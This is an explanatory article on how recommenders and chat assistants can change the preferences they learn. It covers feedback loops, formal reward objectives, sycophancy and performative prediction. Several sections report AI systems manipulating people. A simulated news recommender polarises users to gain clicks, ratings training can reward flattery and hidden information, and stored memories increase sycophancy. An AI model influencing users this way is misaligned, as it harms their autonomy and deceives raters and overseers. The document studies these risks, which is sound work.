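# When AI Systems Change the Preferences They Learn

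## How a system that learns preferences also changes them

Many AI systems adapt to the people who use them. A recommender system, the software that selects which videos, posts or products a person sees, estimates each person's tastes from clicks and viewing time. A chat assistant can adapt through the ratings people give its answers and through notes it stores about earlier conversations. These systems also influence their users, because what someone watches or reads today affects what they want tomorrow, and the system then learns from those later choices. In *Human-AI coevolution*, Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025) use the title phrase for this process, in which people and algorithms continuously influence each other. Librarians and television advertisements influenced taste long before these systems existed, but the authors think the combination of reach, personal detail, speed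 and a lasting record of both the suggestions and the responses is new.

### One user and a video recommender

Suppose Maya opens a video app that has 100 kinds of video and shows her five at a time. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) simulated a similar system in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, and their rules give numbers for her case.

The app first chooses five kinds of video to show. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose, given what it has observed. A common policy is to show whatever has the highest predicted chance of a click. Maya clicks on some of the five. Her clicks depend on her preferences, meaning what she would choose or rate higher at that moment, which nobody observes directly. Jiang and colleagues represent her interest in each kind of video by a number, μ, and calculate her chance of clicking as 1/(1 + e^(−μ)). An interest of 0 gives a 50% chance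 of a click, and an interest of 0.5 gives 62%.

The app then updates its model of Maya. If she clicked on cycling videos, their predicted click rate rises and the app shows them more often. Cookery videos drop out of the five. Since Maya no longer sees them, the app gets no more evidence about whether she would like them.

Maya changes as well as the app. For a typical self-reinforcing item in the simulation, each click raises her interest by a small amount, and each showing she ignores lowers it by the same amount. If that amount is 0.01, the top of the simulated range, and her interest in cycling starts at 0.5, each showing at first adds roughly 0.0025 on average, because she clicks more often than she ignores. As her interest rises, she clicks more often, so it rises faster. Along the average path, her chance of clicking on a cycling video goes from 62% to above 95% after 500 showings.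 If she had started at −0.5, the same rule would have turned her against cycling.

Jiang and colleagues simulated five recommenders for 5,000 steps. With four of them, both the recommendations and the user's strongest interests quickly narrowed to the five items that clicks reinforced most. The fifth picked items at random, and interests still shifted, but slowly. The researchers prove that under their rule for how interests change, interest in any item that keeps appearing goes to an extreme, and the recommender affects only how fast. Under other rules, interest can settle. For example, if it follows μ(t+1) = (1 + k)μ(t) + b, it generally grows without limit when k is positive but settles at −b/k when k is between −2 and 0. The simulation describes a viewer whose taste reinforces itself, but it doesn't show how many real viewers are like that.

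*Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025), a literature review, uses a classification by Pagan and colleagues to distinguish two feedback loops that operate here at once. In an "ML model" feedback loop, a system retrains on items that it selected itself. In an "individual" feedback loop, users change their preferences in response to the suggestions. Fixing one loop may not fix the other. For example, reweighting the training data to account for the cookery videos Maya never saw does not change her acquired taste for cycling.

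### The same loop in a chat assistant

A chat assistant can go round this loop through ratings or through memory.

When a system learns from ratings, a developer asks people to score answers and uses the scores to fit a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate an output. The developer then trains the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Some users of the new version come to prefer its manner, and their ratings then shape the next reward model. If the developer pools everyone's ratings, a taste that some users acquired from the assistant also affects the answers other users get. If a model were fitted to Maya alone, her interest in cycling would not affect other users' answers in this way.

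*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a therapy chatbot with a personal reward model. The developer fits the reward model to the initial preferences of a user, Charlie, and then trains the chatbot to score well on it over long simulated conversations. If Charlie begins by endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot may well encourage them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Charlie prefers soothing answers, but his values, the longer-lasting standards by which he would judge that preference, may include a wish to cope without constant reassurance. The case shows that a system can influence a person's preferences by keeping them from changing.

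Memory can shift an assistant's answers without any retraining. The assistant stores a note that a user holds some opinion, the note enters later conversations, and the answers there lean towards that opinion. *PersistBench* (2026), a test of long-term memory in language models, calls this memory-induced sycophancy, which occurs when stored beliefs or attributes inappropriately influence an answer that ought to be neutral and factual. (Sycophancy in general is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest.) The effect varies by model. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that memory profiles of the user were associated with more agreement, but not in Llama 4 Scout, possibly because that model builds poor profiles.

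The assistant's own past behaviour can also enter the record. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) reports an experiment in which assistants either supported or pushed back on simulated users' incorrect opinions. For Zep, a memory system, pushback in earlier chats cut the later sycophancy rate from 24.8% to 15.7% on the MIST-Moral test set and from 8.5% to 3.6% on MIST-Science. Zep therefore appears to retain the assistant's stance along with the user's claim, so agreement in one chat makes agreement in later chats more likely. When users took back a mistaken claim, the memory systems readily incorporated the correction. These results concern how stored beliefs affect answers. Because the users were simulated, the experiment cannot show whether those answers then strengthen a real person's belief, which would complete the feedback loop.

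### Four things that look alike

Suppose Maya now clicks on cycling videos nine times out of ten, up from six. The increase the app's developer sees could have four quite different explanations.

The app may have learned her preference better without changing it. In that case, she always liked road racing and disliked mountain biking, and the app has become better at choosing which to show her. This is what most people hope a recommender does.

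A user's behaviour can also change while her preferences stay the same. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated users whose preferences were held constant. These users chose items by multiplying each item's known appeal by a factor that fell with its place in the list, n^(−0.8) for the nth item, so they chose the tenth item over the first only if its appeal was more than six times as great. The researchers then measured how much similar users' choices overlapped, compared with the overlap under ideal recommendations. After a single round of training, the excess overlap was mild and faded. When the recommender retrained repeatedly on choices it had influenced, the overlap kept growing without a matching gain in what users got out of the items, and the users who did worst tended to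 be those whose choices had converged most. Someone looking at the click logs might have concluded that tastes were converging, even though the users' preferences never changed.

Preferences can also change as a side effect. In *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) point to mere exposure, the tendency of people to like what they see often. They also cite an experiment in which Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) secretly altered participants' stated preferences, and participants often adjusted their views to match the false record. That result should concern anyone who designs a memory feature. Ashton and Franklin add that a history of behaviour itself forms preferences, so a change in what Maya clicks may also change what she prefers. None of these effects requires an objective that rewards the change. Interests drifted even under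 Jiang and colleagues' random recommender, which had no objective.

The remaining possibility is that the preference changed because the objective rewards the change. This can depend on the horizon, which is the number of future steps whose reward the developer trains the system to maximise. A myopic recommender has a horizon of one, so it gets credit only for the next click. With a longer horizon, a recommender can get more clicks overall by giving up a few now to move Maya towards a taste that yields more later. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) explain that some tastes may yield more because there is more content to satisfy them, or because they are strong and produce more engagement than lukewarm ones. An objective has an influence incentive if every policy that is best by that objective changes people's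 preferences, compared with how they would have developed otherwise. An objective can have this incentive even if the system has no intentions.

One of Jiang and colleagues' recommenders gives a rough picture of this. It ranked items by how fast a click would shift the user's interest, ignored how much the user liked them now, and drove interests to extremes fastest by a wide margin. The authors describe it as maximising long-run clicks. That can hold only for items whose appeal is rising, since in their own runs the rule also drove some interests down, and a disliked video earns nothing. They also handed it the true rates of drift, which no real system has. A chat version comes from Carroll, Foote and colleagues. Alice asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse her future requests for unhealthy food. If the developer trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, soothing her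 worries about health may score better than urging good habits on her, and she ends up eating badly and truly satisfied. (The same authors supply a formal model for working out when an objective rewards this.)

The last two cases need different fixes. When the change in preferences is a side effect, a developer may reduce it by varying what people see, but when the objective rewards the change, a better optimiser will produce more of it.

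### Why accurate prediction does not settle the matter

Suppose that Maya's app predicts her clicks on cycling videos almost perfectly. She may have loved cycling before she installed the app, which learned this from a few weeks of clicks. Or she may have had no particular view of cycling and grown fond of it after the app showed her videos that other people had clicked on. In either case, by the tenth week the app shows the same videos, she makes the same clicks, and the app makes the same errors. Accuracy measures only whether predictions match her choices, so it cannot distinguish an app that learned her preference from one that changed it.

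Engagement metrics can also miss changes in preferences. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues note that a system could completely overwrite a user's preferences and still perform well by the usual metrics, so long as the user stayed engaged. Testing on held-back data does not help much either if an earlier recommender influenced those data, because, as Chaney and colleagues warn, such tests favour systems resembling that recommender. Accuracy can also make the drift worse. In Jiang and colleagues' simulation, a recommender with exact knowledge of users' current interests pushed those interests to extremes faster than the two that had to learn them from clicks.

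Early logs are some help, because a click rate that starts near 50% and climbs fits the second history. But the rate would also climb if Maya had always been disposed to enjoy cycling and needed a few videos to find out.

Telling the histories apart would require a baseline to compare with Maya's actual preferences, such as how her tastes would have developed without the app. The induced preference shift is the part of the change, measured against that baseline, that the system caused. Ashton and Franklin conclude that it "becomes impossible to know" whether a system is doing a good job or has altered its users so that it appears to. This seems right about a system's ordinary logs but too strong in general. A company that randomly assigns users to different recommenders can estimate the average difference between the groups. It still cannot tell which history is Maya's, and it still has to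 infer preferences from what people do. The choice of comparison group also matters. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues propose a recommender that shows random items as a stand-in for having no recommender, but random items also changed interests in the 2019 simulation.

### Where the concern came from

The two simulations supplied much of the early technical case, but the argument that drew wider attention came from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Ashton and Franklin name it as the origin of their own work. Social media algorithms typically maximise the probability of a click. Russell writes in *Human Compatible* (2019) that the "solution is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than to show people what they like. Predictable users are easier to supply with things they will click on. He adds that people with more extreme political views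 tend to be more predictable, so maximising clicks tends to push users towards extremes.

The simple model supports part of this claim, that extreme tastes are easier to predict. A prediction that Maya will click is wrong 38% of the time if her click rate is 62%, but only 5% of the time if it is 95%. This does not establish what deployed systems do. A myopic click maximiser gains nothing today from making Maya easier to predict next month, so if it changes her preferences, it does so as a side effect. Russell gives no data in the passage, though he goes on to list the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

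The Effective Altruism Forum post *is there evidence that recommender systems are changing* accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave as Russell describes, but doubts that present ones do. It argues that making people more predictable is hard, and that noise and the easier gains from serving existing tastes would swamp any benefit. It also distinguishes giving people new information from changing what they want, since introducing a viewer to an unfamiliar channel may make their next clicks easier to predict without changing their preferences. On the other side, the same page cites a Facebook experiment that used reinforcement learning, which can plan several steps ahead, to adjust notifications, though it leaves open whether a myopic method would have worked as well. The doubt was fair, because only evidence from real users can settle the question. Three years after the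 book, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, including Russell, wrote that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice.

### What an assessor has to ask

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues recommend that, before deploying a recommender, designers first estimate the preference shifts it would cause, then evaluate whether those shifts are unwanted and, where necessary, optimise to avoid them. An assessor has to start earlier, with the data and the objective.

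1. Does the loop close, and how quickly? Answering this takes a record of what the system showed, how people responded, and when the developer retrained on those responses. Pedreschi and colleagues observe that existing datasets typically hold only the choices.
2. Which preferences does the training objective reward, and over what horizon?
3. When the developer retrains on later clicks or ratings, would the data look any different if the system had instilled the preference itself?
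4. Which changes are acceptable, and do the person's values before the change or after it decide?
5. Can the developer predict the shift against a stated baseline before release, and what does preventing it cost in usefulness?
6. Can the developer stop the system from using influence on people as a means to a higher score?
7. What do tests of the finished system and measurements on real users show, and do they capture preferences or only behaviour?
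8. If a large population uses the same system, do its members' values converge, and could they still change course afterwards?

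## Working out which preferences the training objective rewards

Every score in a training objective reflects a person's evaluation at a particular time, and the system may already have influenced that person. When Maya clicks on a cycling video in week ten, her app records a success, but by then she has watched ten weeks of cycling videos. The developer could instead have asked what Maya would have thought of that video in week one, or what she thinks of all ten weeks looking back. These evaluations can differ, and training will favour whatever scores well on the one the developer uses. So the first thing to establish is whether the objective scores each step using the person's evaluation from before, during or after the system's influence.

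Developers rarely make this choice on purpose. They usually write down a single reward function, as if each person had only one, and the way they collect feedback then determines the choice. The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues that described Charlie's therapy chatbot also presents a formal model that makes the choice explicit.

### A decision problem in which the person can change

Their model extends the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical description of a system that acts step by step. An MDP has a set of states S (the situations that can arise), a set of actions A, a transition function T(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of each next state, and a fixed reward function R(s, a, s′) that scores each step. The best policy has the highest expected total score over a horizon of H steps.

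A Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP, has five parts, ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩:

- S and A are the states and actions, as before.
- Θ is the set of cognitive states the person can be in. A cognitive state θ includes anything about the person that affects how they judge the system's actions, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) gives the probability of the next situation and the next cognitive state together. Influence enters the model here, because the action a can affect both.
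- R_θ(s, a, s′) is a family of reward functions, one for each cognitive state, so two versions of the same person can score the same step differently.

The model also lets a person in one cognitive state score steps that happen while they are in another. For example, a man who dislikes conspiracy theories may want an app to keep them from him even if he someday comes to enjoy them, and the model can represent that wish.

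Carroll and colleagues argue that adding θ to the state of an ordinary MDP doesn't settle which objective to use. If the engineer scores each step by the person's cognitive state at that time, that is already a choice of objective, and a questionable one. Otherwise, the engineer still has to choose. They also prove that once someone has chosen an objective, an ordinary MDP whose state includes the whole history can express it. The new notation is therefore useful only for making the choice.

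In Carroll and colleagues' model, a person's reward function is whatever the best available learning method would infer from that person at that moment, including any mistakes the method makes. The method may infer that people prefer clickbait, or that a weak chess player is trying to lose. It may also treat a new belief or a full stomach as a new preference. So a change in the learned reward function doesn't by itself show that someone's preferences changed.

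As its baseline, the model uses an inaction policy, π_noop, which always does nothing. Under π_noop the person's cognitive states follow some probability distribution over sequences θ₀, θ₁, θ₂ and so on. A policy influences the person if it produces a different distribution, and an objective has an influence incentive, as before, when all its optimal policies do so. (A recommender has to show something, so "doing nothing" is harder to define in practice than on paper.)

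This definition deliberately includes side effects. Suppose a developer rewarded a policy only for acting as randomly as possible. That reward has nothing to do with the user, but if random actions happened to change the user's preferences, the objective would have an influence incentive in this sense. Other researchers use "incentive" only when changing the person is a way to get the reward, so it helps to check which sense an author means.

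A DR-MDP is *normatively ambiguous* when no single policy is optimal by every reward function the person could come to have. A policy that every version of the person would consider best is the natural one to choose, but when there is none, someone has to decide which version's judgement to use.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, a system can either show a user, Bob, conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. Natural Bob scores a step with conspiracy content at −100 and a step without it at +10, while influenced Bob scores them at +100 and −100. (The figures for doing nothing come from a mathematically identical example in the paper's appendix.) The problem is normatively ambiguous because natural Bob wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories and influenced Bob wants it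 to always show them.

Suppose the system adds up Bob's scores as he gives them. Natural Bob gives the first conspiracy video −100, and influenced Bob gives every later one +100. Over H steps, constant influence totals −100 + 100(H − 1), or 100H − 200, while doing nothing totals 10H. Inaction scores higher over two steps, by 20 to 0, but influence scores higher over three steps, by 100 to 30, and over any longer period.

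Over ten steps, the same behaviour gets very different totals depending on which Bob does the scoring:

| Whose evaluation counts | Never show conspiracies | Always show conspiracies |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | +100 | −1,000 |
| Bob as he is at each step | +100 | +800 |
| Bob as he is at the end | +100 | +1,000 |

Most people will feel that the top row is right and that influenced Bob's approval shouldn't count. The payoffs can't be the reason, because the appendix example has the same payoffs and many readers who would protect Bob would favour influence there. In that example, an AI personal trainer can nudge Diana to exercise when she is tired and scrolling on her sofa. She scores a nudge at −100 when tired and +100 when energised, and when energised she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Carroll and colleagues conclude that even if there is a right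 objective, it may not be identifiable from the mathematical structure alone.

This is a problem for anyone building a general-purpose assistant, whose users will include people like Bob and people like Diana. One possible objection is that the model leaves out what distinguishes the two cases, such as whether the system deceived the person. The paper acknowledges that its result depends partly on an incomplete description, but expresses doubt that a developer could ever elicit everything relevant.

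### Real-time reward

Write R(θ, t) for the score that the person, in cognitive state θ, would give to what happens at step t. The *real-time reward* objective scores each step by the person as they are at that step:

Σ R(θₜ, t), summed from t = 0 to H − 1.

This is close to what developers do when they train a recommender by reinforcement learning to maximise its total reward over many steps. They usually reward engagement, such as clicks, and each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. An assistant would have a similar objective if its developer collected a thumbs-up or thumbs-down after every reply and trained it to maximise the total over a conversation.

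A policy can raise its total under the real-time objective by changing the person's preferences, because the objective scores each moment by the preferences the person has at the time. This way of scoring is appealing because the person living through a moment seems best placed to judge it. A small example in the appendix shows the problem. In state A, a person scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0. In state B, they score inaction at 25 and influence at 20. Influence moves them to B, and inaction returns them to A. The person prefers inaction in both states, so there is no ambiguity about what the system should do. Starting in A, constant inaction earns 50 over ten steps, while influencing the person nine times and then stopping earns 185. The real-time objective selects a policy that the person would reject in either state, because they score everything higher in state B.

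A defender of real-time reward could say that if Bob's scores are accurate, turning him into a conspiracy theorist is best for him. Carroll and colleagues reply that this requires the scores of different selves to be comparable, which philosophers and economists dispute. The defender might then say that natural Bob should have scored the first video much lower than −100, given everything that would follow from it. But if natural Bob may adjust his scores to get the outcome he wants, so may influenced Bob, and each could keep adjusting to outweigh the other forever. The reply seems to show that adding up the scores requires taking a moral position, but it doesn't show that happiness at the time should count for nothing.

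### A simulated news recommender

Bob's example shows which policy is best by the real-time objective, but a training algorithm might never find that policy. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Evans and Kasirzadeh (2021) tested whether an algorithm would.

Evans and Kasirzadeh give the example of two students who have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics, one out of interest in politics and the other because his friends were in the photographs. A recommender has identical records for both, although only the first is likely to click on an article about federal politics. The students differ in their preferences, which are hidden from the recommender. Recommendations also affect those preferences, so there is a causal path from a recommendation, through the user's preferences, to later reward. Evans and Kasirzadeh call user tampering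 *learnable* if a recommender can get more reward by using that path. They say that a recommender *exploits* it if its policy differs from the one that the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on preferences. Anyone with a simulator could check for exploitation by training the policy again with that effect switched off and comparing the two policies.

In the simulation, a recommender makes 30 recommendations to one user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns a reward of 1 for every click. Each user has three click probabilities, one for each type of source. A "strong left" user, for instance, starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two types. The other four training users are a moderate left user, a centrist, and two right-wing users whose probabilities mirror those of the left-wing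 users. Whenever a left-wing or right-wing user sees an article from the opposing side, their chance of clicking on their own side's articles is multiplied by a random factor between 1.01 and 1.10, up to a ceiling of 75%. The recommender observes only how many articles it has shown from each source and how many the user clicked.

The researchers trained the recommender with Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action in each state, and then ran 10,000 evaluation episodes for each user. With left-wing users, the policy spent roughly the first quarter of an episode on centrist and left-wing articles, which draw different responses from different kinds of user. In the second quarter it mostly showed right-wing articles, which these users seldom clicked. In the second half it mostly showed left-wing articles, which they now clicked more often. It did the reverse with right-wing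 users. The centrist user, whom the polarisation rule did not affect, got recommendations roughly in proportion to their initial tastes. The same three phases appeared with users who were not in the training data, and retraining consistently produced the same strategy.

The simulation's rules explain why showing right-wing articles first can get more clicks from a left-wing user. For the strong left user with 23 recommendations to go, showing only left-wing articles gets about 9.2 clicks on average. Showing eight right-wing articles first gets 0.8 clicks, but raises the chance of a click on a left-wing article from 40% to about 61%. The remaining 15 articles then get about 9.2 clicks, for a total of 10. The training algorithm found this strategy even though it increases clicks by less than 10%.

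This may also explain why a crude comparison policy earned a similar total. That policy recommended at random for the first third of the episode and then stuck with the most successful source. Evans and Kasirzadeh take its result as a sign that safer policies can do about as well, but the comparison policy still influenced users. Its random phase would show a left-wing user about three right-wing articles on average, enough to raise a 40% click rate to about 48%.

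The experiment shows that an ordinary learning algorithm can discover this kind of strategy without being programmed to use it. It doesn't show how often real recommenders do so. The researchers wrote the polarisation rule themselves, loosely following field research in which exposure to opposing views increased polarisation, and they describe it as a significant simplification. For example, the rule doesn't allow for users closing the app after eight articles they dislike. They also chose a simple form of Q-learning that provably converges to the optimal policy, while the deep-learning versions that industry would use are not guaranteed to converge to it. In an early version of the paper, they concluded that a media recommender built only with reinforcement learning is either unsafe or almost certainly not commercially viable. In a revised version, they urge "significant caution" instead,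 which fits the evidence better.

### Final reward

The *final reward* objective scores every step by the person as they are at the end:

Σ R(θ_H, t), summed from t = 0 to H − 1.

A developer comes close to this objective by asking users to rate a whole conversation once it is over, because they then judge it by the preferences they have after the conversation. Carroll and colleagues also place the standard way of training language models on human ratings in this category. A rater reads two complete answers before picking the better one, so both can influence the rater's opinion first.

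A good reason to ask people afterwards is that they often know more by then and have had time to reflect. But final reward gives the same credit to an opinion that improved through reflection as to one the system talked the person into. It also ignores the person's earlier judgement completely, which makes it more permissive than real-time reward. Under real-time reward, Bob's system lost 100 points for the first conspiracy video, so influencing him took three steps to become worthwhile. Under final reward, it is worthwhile with a horizon of one, because Bob scores that first video with the preferences he has after watching it and gives it +100.

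In a language model, the corresponding failure is an answer that gets a high rating by manipulating the rater. Carroll and colleagues list flattery, an authoritative tone and hiding information as methods that such training could reward, and they suggest that this partly explains sycophancy. If hired raters supply the scores, however, the direct incentive is to influence the raters. Users are affected indirectly, because the model brings the habits that swayed the raters to its conversations with users, who may or may not be swayed too. An assessor should therefore find out whether the people who score the system also use it.

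### Initial reward

Since both of these objectives let the system influence its own judge, it is tempting to fix the judge in advance. The *initial reward* objective does this:

Σ R(θ₀, t), summed from t = 0 to H − 1.

A developer approximates this objective by learning a reward model once, at the start, and then training the system to maximise that model's score over long interactions. The system can no longer raise its score by making the person easier to please, which removes the most direct reason to influence them. This works well in Bob's case, provided he starts in his natural state.

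If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer learns the reward model, the best policy is to keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he drifts back to his natural state by chance, the best policy is to make him a conspiracy theorist again, against his wishes at the time. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in, and it is the mechanism behind Charlie's chatbot. Relearning the reward model later may not help if the policy has kept the person's preferences from changing, because the person will express the same preference again.

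A thought experiment based on the video game *Overcooked* illustrates lock-in. A robot and a person make soup together. The person can put onions in pots or deliver finished dishes, and doing either task makes them enjoy it more. Suppose the person starts out caring only about deliveries, but wanders across the kitchen and could easily drop an onion in a pot on the way back, which would help the team. A robot that maximises initial reward has a reason to block them, because adding one onion would make them enjoy adding onions and draw them away from the deliveries they originally valued. A robot that maximises real-time reward has a reason to steer them towards onions. Each dish takes three onions and only one delivery, so a person who enjoys adding onions gets more enjoyment per dish, and the robot can gain by blocking the plates until the person switches to onions.

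Initial reward can also move people away from their initial preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit's 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy, but he isn't pursuing it. His AI assistant could motivate him to pursue it, but if he becomes a poet, he will hate it.

By Derek's initial preferences, a life spent writing poetry is the best outcome, so the best policy is to encourage him to start and to keep encouraging him. But once he is a poet, he no longer wants to be one, and he scores each further step of his life at −10. The objective still counts each of those steps as a success because it scores them only by his initial preferences. Scoring by fixed preferences stops the system from gaining by changing what a person wants, but the life the person initially wants may itself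 change them. Making the later Derek's dislike stronger can make the outcome arbitrarily bad by his own later judgement.

Real-time reward gives the right result for Derek, at least in the authors' view, because it counts his unhappy years against the plan, so the assistant leaves him alone. In Bob's case, though, real-time reward led to ruin, while initial reward protected him. An objective that works well in one example can fail in the next, so a developer can't validate it by testing it on a single kind of influence. Other objectives compare the person with how they would have developed without the system, but these have problems too.

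### How closely do real systems match these objectives?

Carroll and colleagues concede that nobody trains a system on exactly these formulas. Which formula a method resembles depends on what counts as a step, whether people's preferences changed while they were giving feedback, and whether they were judging their own interactions or somebody else's. They classify the standard method of training language models on ratings as final reward if each word fragment counts as a step, and admit that this is "somewhat stretching" the idea of preference change. They also list the same method among their myopic objectives.

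An exact match requires three assumptions. The system's record of a situation must be detailed enough to reveal the person's cognitive state. Different people in the same cognitive state must change in the same way. And the training data must cover the situations and cognitive states that the system will encounter in use. The first assumption can easily fail, as it does for the two students with identical click histories.

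They reply that dropping the assumptions makes things worse. Without them, a learned reward function mixes the judgements of many people in many cognitive states, with weights that nobody chose. Maximising such a mixture amounts to maximising the preferences of one fixed and possibly imaginary person, and Derek's case shows that a fixed judge doesn't prevent harmful influence. The mixture could strike the right balance between people's different selves only by luck. They therefore regard their neat classification as a favourable reading of current practice.

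This is a reason not to expect messy training to remove the problem, but it is weaker as a claim about any particular product. An arbitrary mixture might reward harmful influence strongly or hardly at all, and the argument gives no way to tell which. Even if the objective rewards such influence, training may not find a policy that exerts it. The formulas give an assessor specific things to look up: who supplied each score, what the system had already shown them by then, and which earlier steps the score rewards. Clicks logged during use suggest the problems of real-time reward, ratings collected afterwards suggest those of final reward, and a reward model that the developer fitted once and kept suggests lock-in.

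Later work has been quicker to accept this diagnosis than to find a solution. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) takes from the DR-MDP analysis the point that existing methods each favor the preferences a person has at different times. It argues that even when a model includes preference change, alignment remains underdetermined until someone specifies which of the changing preferences should count.

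## Checking whether retraining confirms values the system instilled

A system will start with some wrong estimates of what a person wants, whichever version of that person the developer decides to serve. Developers usually expect retraining on later clicks and ratings to correct these errors. But if the person's preferences have since moved towards the estimates, the later data will partly match those estimates, and retraining will correct only some of the original error and confirm the rest.

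### A worked example with two rates

The following example is the author's own, with invented numbers. Let t be Maya's taste for cycling videos and m the app's estimate of it, on a scale where 0 means no particular interest and 1 means devotion. Maya starts at t = 0, but the app wrongly starts at m = 1 and shows her cycling videos accordingly. In each round, her taste moves a tenth of the way towards the estimate, because people tend to like what they see often. Retraining moves the estimate three tenths of the way towards her taste:

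t_new = t + a(m − t), with a = 0.1

m_new = m + b(t − m), with b = 0.3

After one round, her taste is 0.1 and the estimate is 0.7. After two, they are 0.16 and 0.52. The gap shrinks by 40% each round, and both numbers settle at 0.25. This happens because bt + am never changes, since each round adds ab(m − t) to bt and subtracts the same amount from am. The sum starts at 0.1, so when t and m both reach x, 0.4x must equal 0.1.

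At that point the prediction error is zero. Retraining has corrected three quarters of the app's initial error, and Maya's taste has shifted to close the remaining quarter. More retraining changes nothing, because the model already fits the data.

In general, a/(a + b) of the error ends up in the person. If the developer relearns faster, with b = 0.9, that share falls to a tenth. If the developer never relearns, as with the initial-reward objective, b is 0 and Maya's taste moves all the way to 1. So frequent retraining reduces the share, but in this model it can't eliminate it.

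Her taste can recover if something besides the app also influences it, such as friends who find cycling dull. Suppose that in each round her taste also moves a fraction c of the way back to 0. The estimate stops moving only when m equals t. The app then no longer moves her taste, but the outside pull still does unless t is 0. Any positive c therefore eventually undoes the whole shift.

The shift can take a long time to fade, though. With c = 0.1, the remaining shift halves about every 10 rounds. With c = 0.01, it halves about every 93 rounds, which is nearly two years if the developer retrains weekly. After 20 rounds at c = 0.01, the estimate is within 0.01 of her taste, but her taste is still 0.22 from where it began. Lock-in is permanent only if there is no outside pull, but a weak pull may be little better in practice.

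Some evidence suggests people have such a pull. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, a standard model of how opinions form, people stay attached to their initial views, and *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (2025) cites extensive empirical support for it. *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (2018) put one such user in a loop with a simple recommender that could offer only articles from the two extremes of a topic. The recommendations still shifted the user's opinion. The same would happen in the two-rate example if the app always showed content at 1, whatever its estimate. Maya's taste would then settle at a/(a + c), or halfway if the two pulls were equal. An outside pull undoes the error completely only if the app shows her what it thinks she likes, rather than something more extreme.

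### When repeated retraining settles down

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study retraining in general. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. Write θ for a model's parameters, D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from deploying that model, and ℓ(z; θ) for its loss, or prediction error, on a data point z. A model θ_PS is *performatively stable* if

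θ_PS = argmin over θ of the average of ℓ(z; θ), with z drawn from D(θ_PS).

No other model fits the data from this model's own deployment better than this model does, so retraining returns the same model. This happens with Maya's app once it reaches 0.25.

Self-confirming predictions are not rare. *Performative Prediction*, a later survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), describes a result that economists proved in the 1950s. If a prediction and its outcome both lie between 0 and 1, and the outcome varies continuously with the prediction, then at least one prediction will come true after it is published. The survey compares stable points to echo chambers, where nothing people hear challenges what they believe.

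Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model under three conditions:

- The loss is β-smooth, which means that its gradient changes by at most β for each unit of change in the parameters or the data.
- The loss is γ-strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards by at least γ everywhere and so has one clear minimum.
- The data are ε-sensitive to the model, with ε < γ/β. Changing the parameters by one unit moves the distribution of the data by at most ε. (The measure is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance one would have to shift probability to turn one distribution into the other.)

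Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If any of the conditions fails, retraining may never settle. In one of the paper's examples, people do the opposite of what the model predicts, and the retrained model alternates forever between predicting 1 and 0. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) shows that retraining on data kept from earlier rounds converges for a broader class of problems. Because this method still converges to a stable model, it makes self-confirmation easier to reach.

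Developers can also declare convergence too early. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, points out that retraining reaches the stable point only in the limit, so developers stop when the updates fall below some threshold. In the two-rate example with c = 0.01, the app's updates fall below 0.01 at the eighth retraining, when Maya's taste is still 0.23 away from where it will end up.

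### Why a stable model need not be good for users

One of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, a coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction, also fits Maya's app. Suppose that without the model's influence, people who own a bicycle click on a cycling video 70% of the time and everyone else clicks 30% of the time. The model predicts 0.5 + θ for owners and 0.5 − θ for the others, and its predictions shift each group's click rate from these starting rates by a fifth of θ, up for owners and down for the others. The developer fits the first model before deployment and gets θ = 0.2. Retraining raises θ to 0.24, then 0.248, and it converges to 0.25. The model is then perfectly calibrated, because it predicts click rates of 75% and 25% and those are the actual rates, but it has widened the gap between the two groups from 40 points to 50.

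Perdomo and colleagues distinguish this from the *performatively optimal* model, which has the lowest loss on the data that follow its own deployment. Here that model has θ = 1/3. It predicts that 83% of owners will click, but only 77% do. Its average squared error is still lower than the stable model's (0.183 against 0.188), because it has pushed people towards behaviour that is easier to predict. Russell warned about this effect. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call it *steering*, as opposed to *learning*, and they show that any model's loss after deployment is the sum of a part that learning can reduce and a part that steering can reduce, so a low error could come from either.

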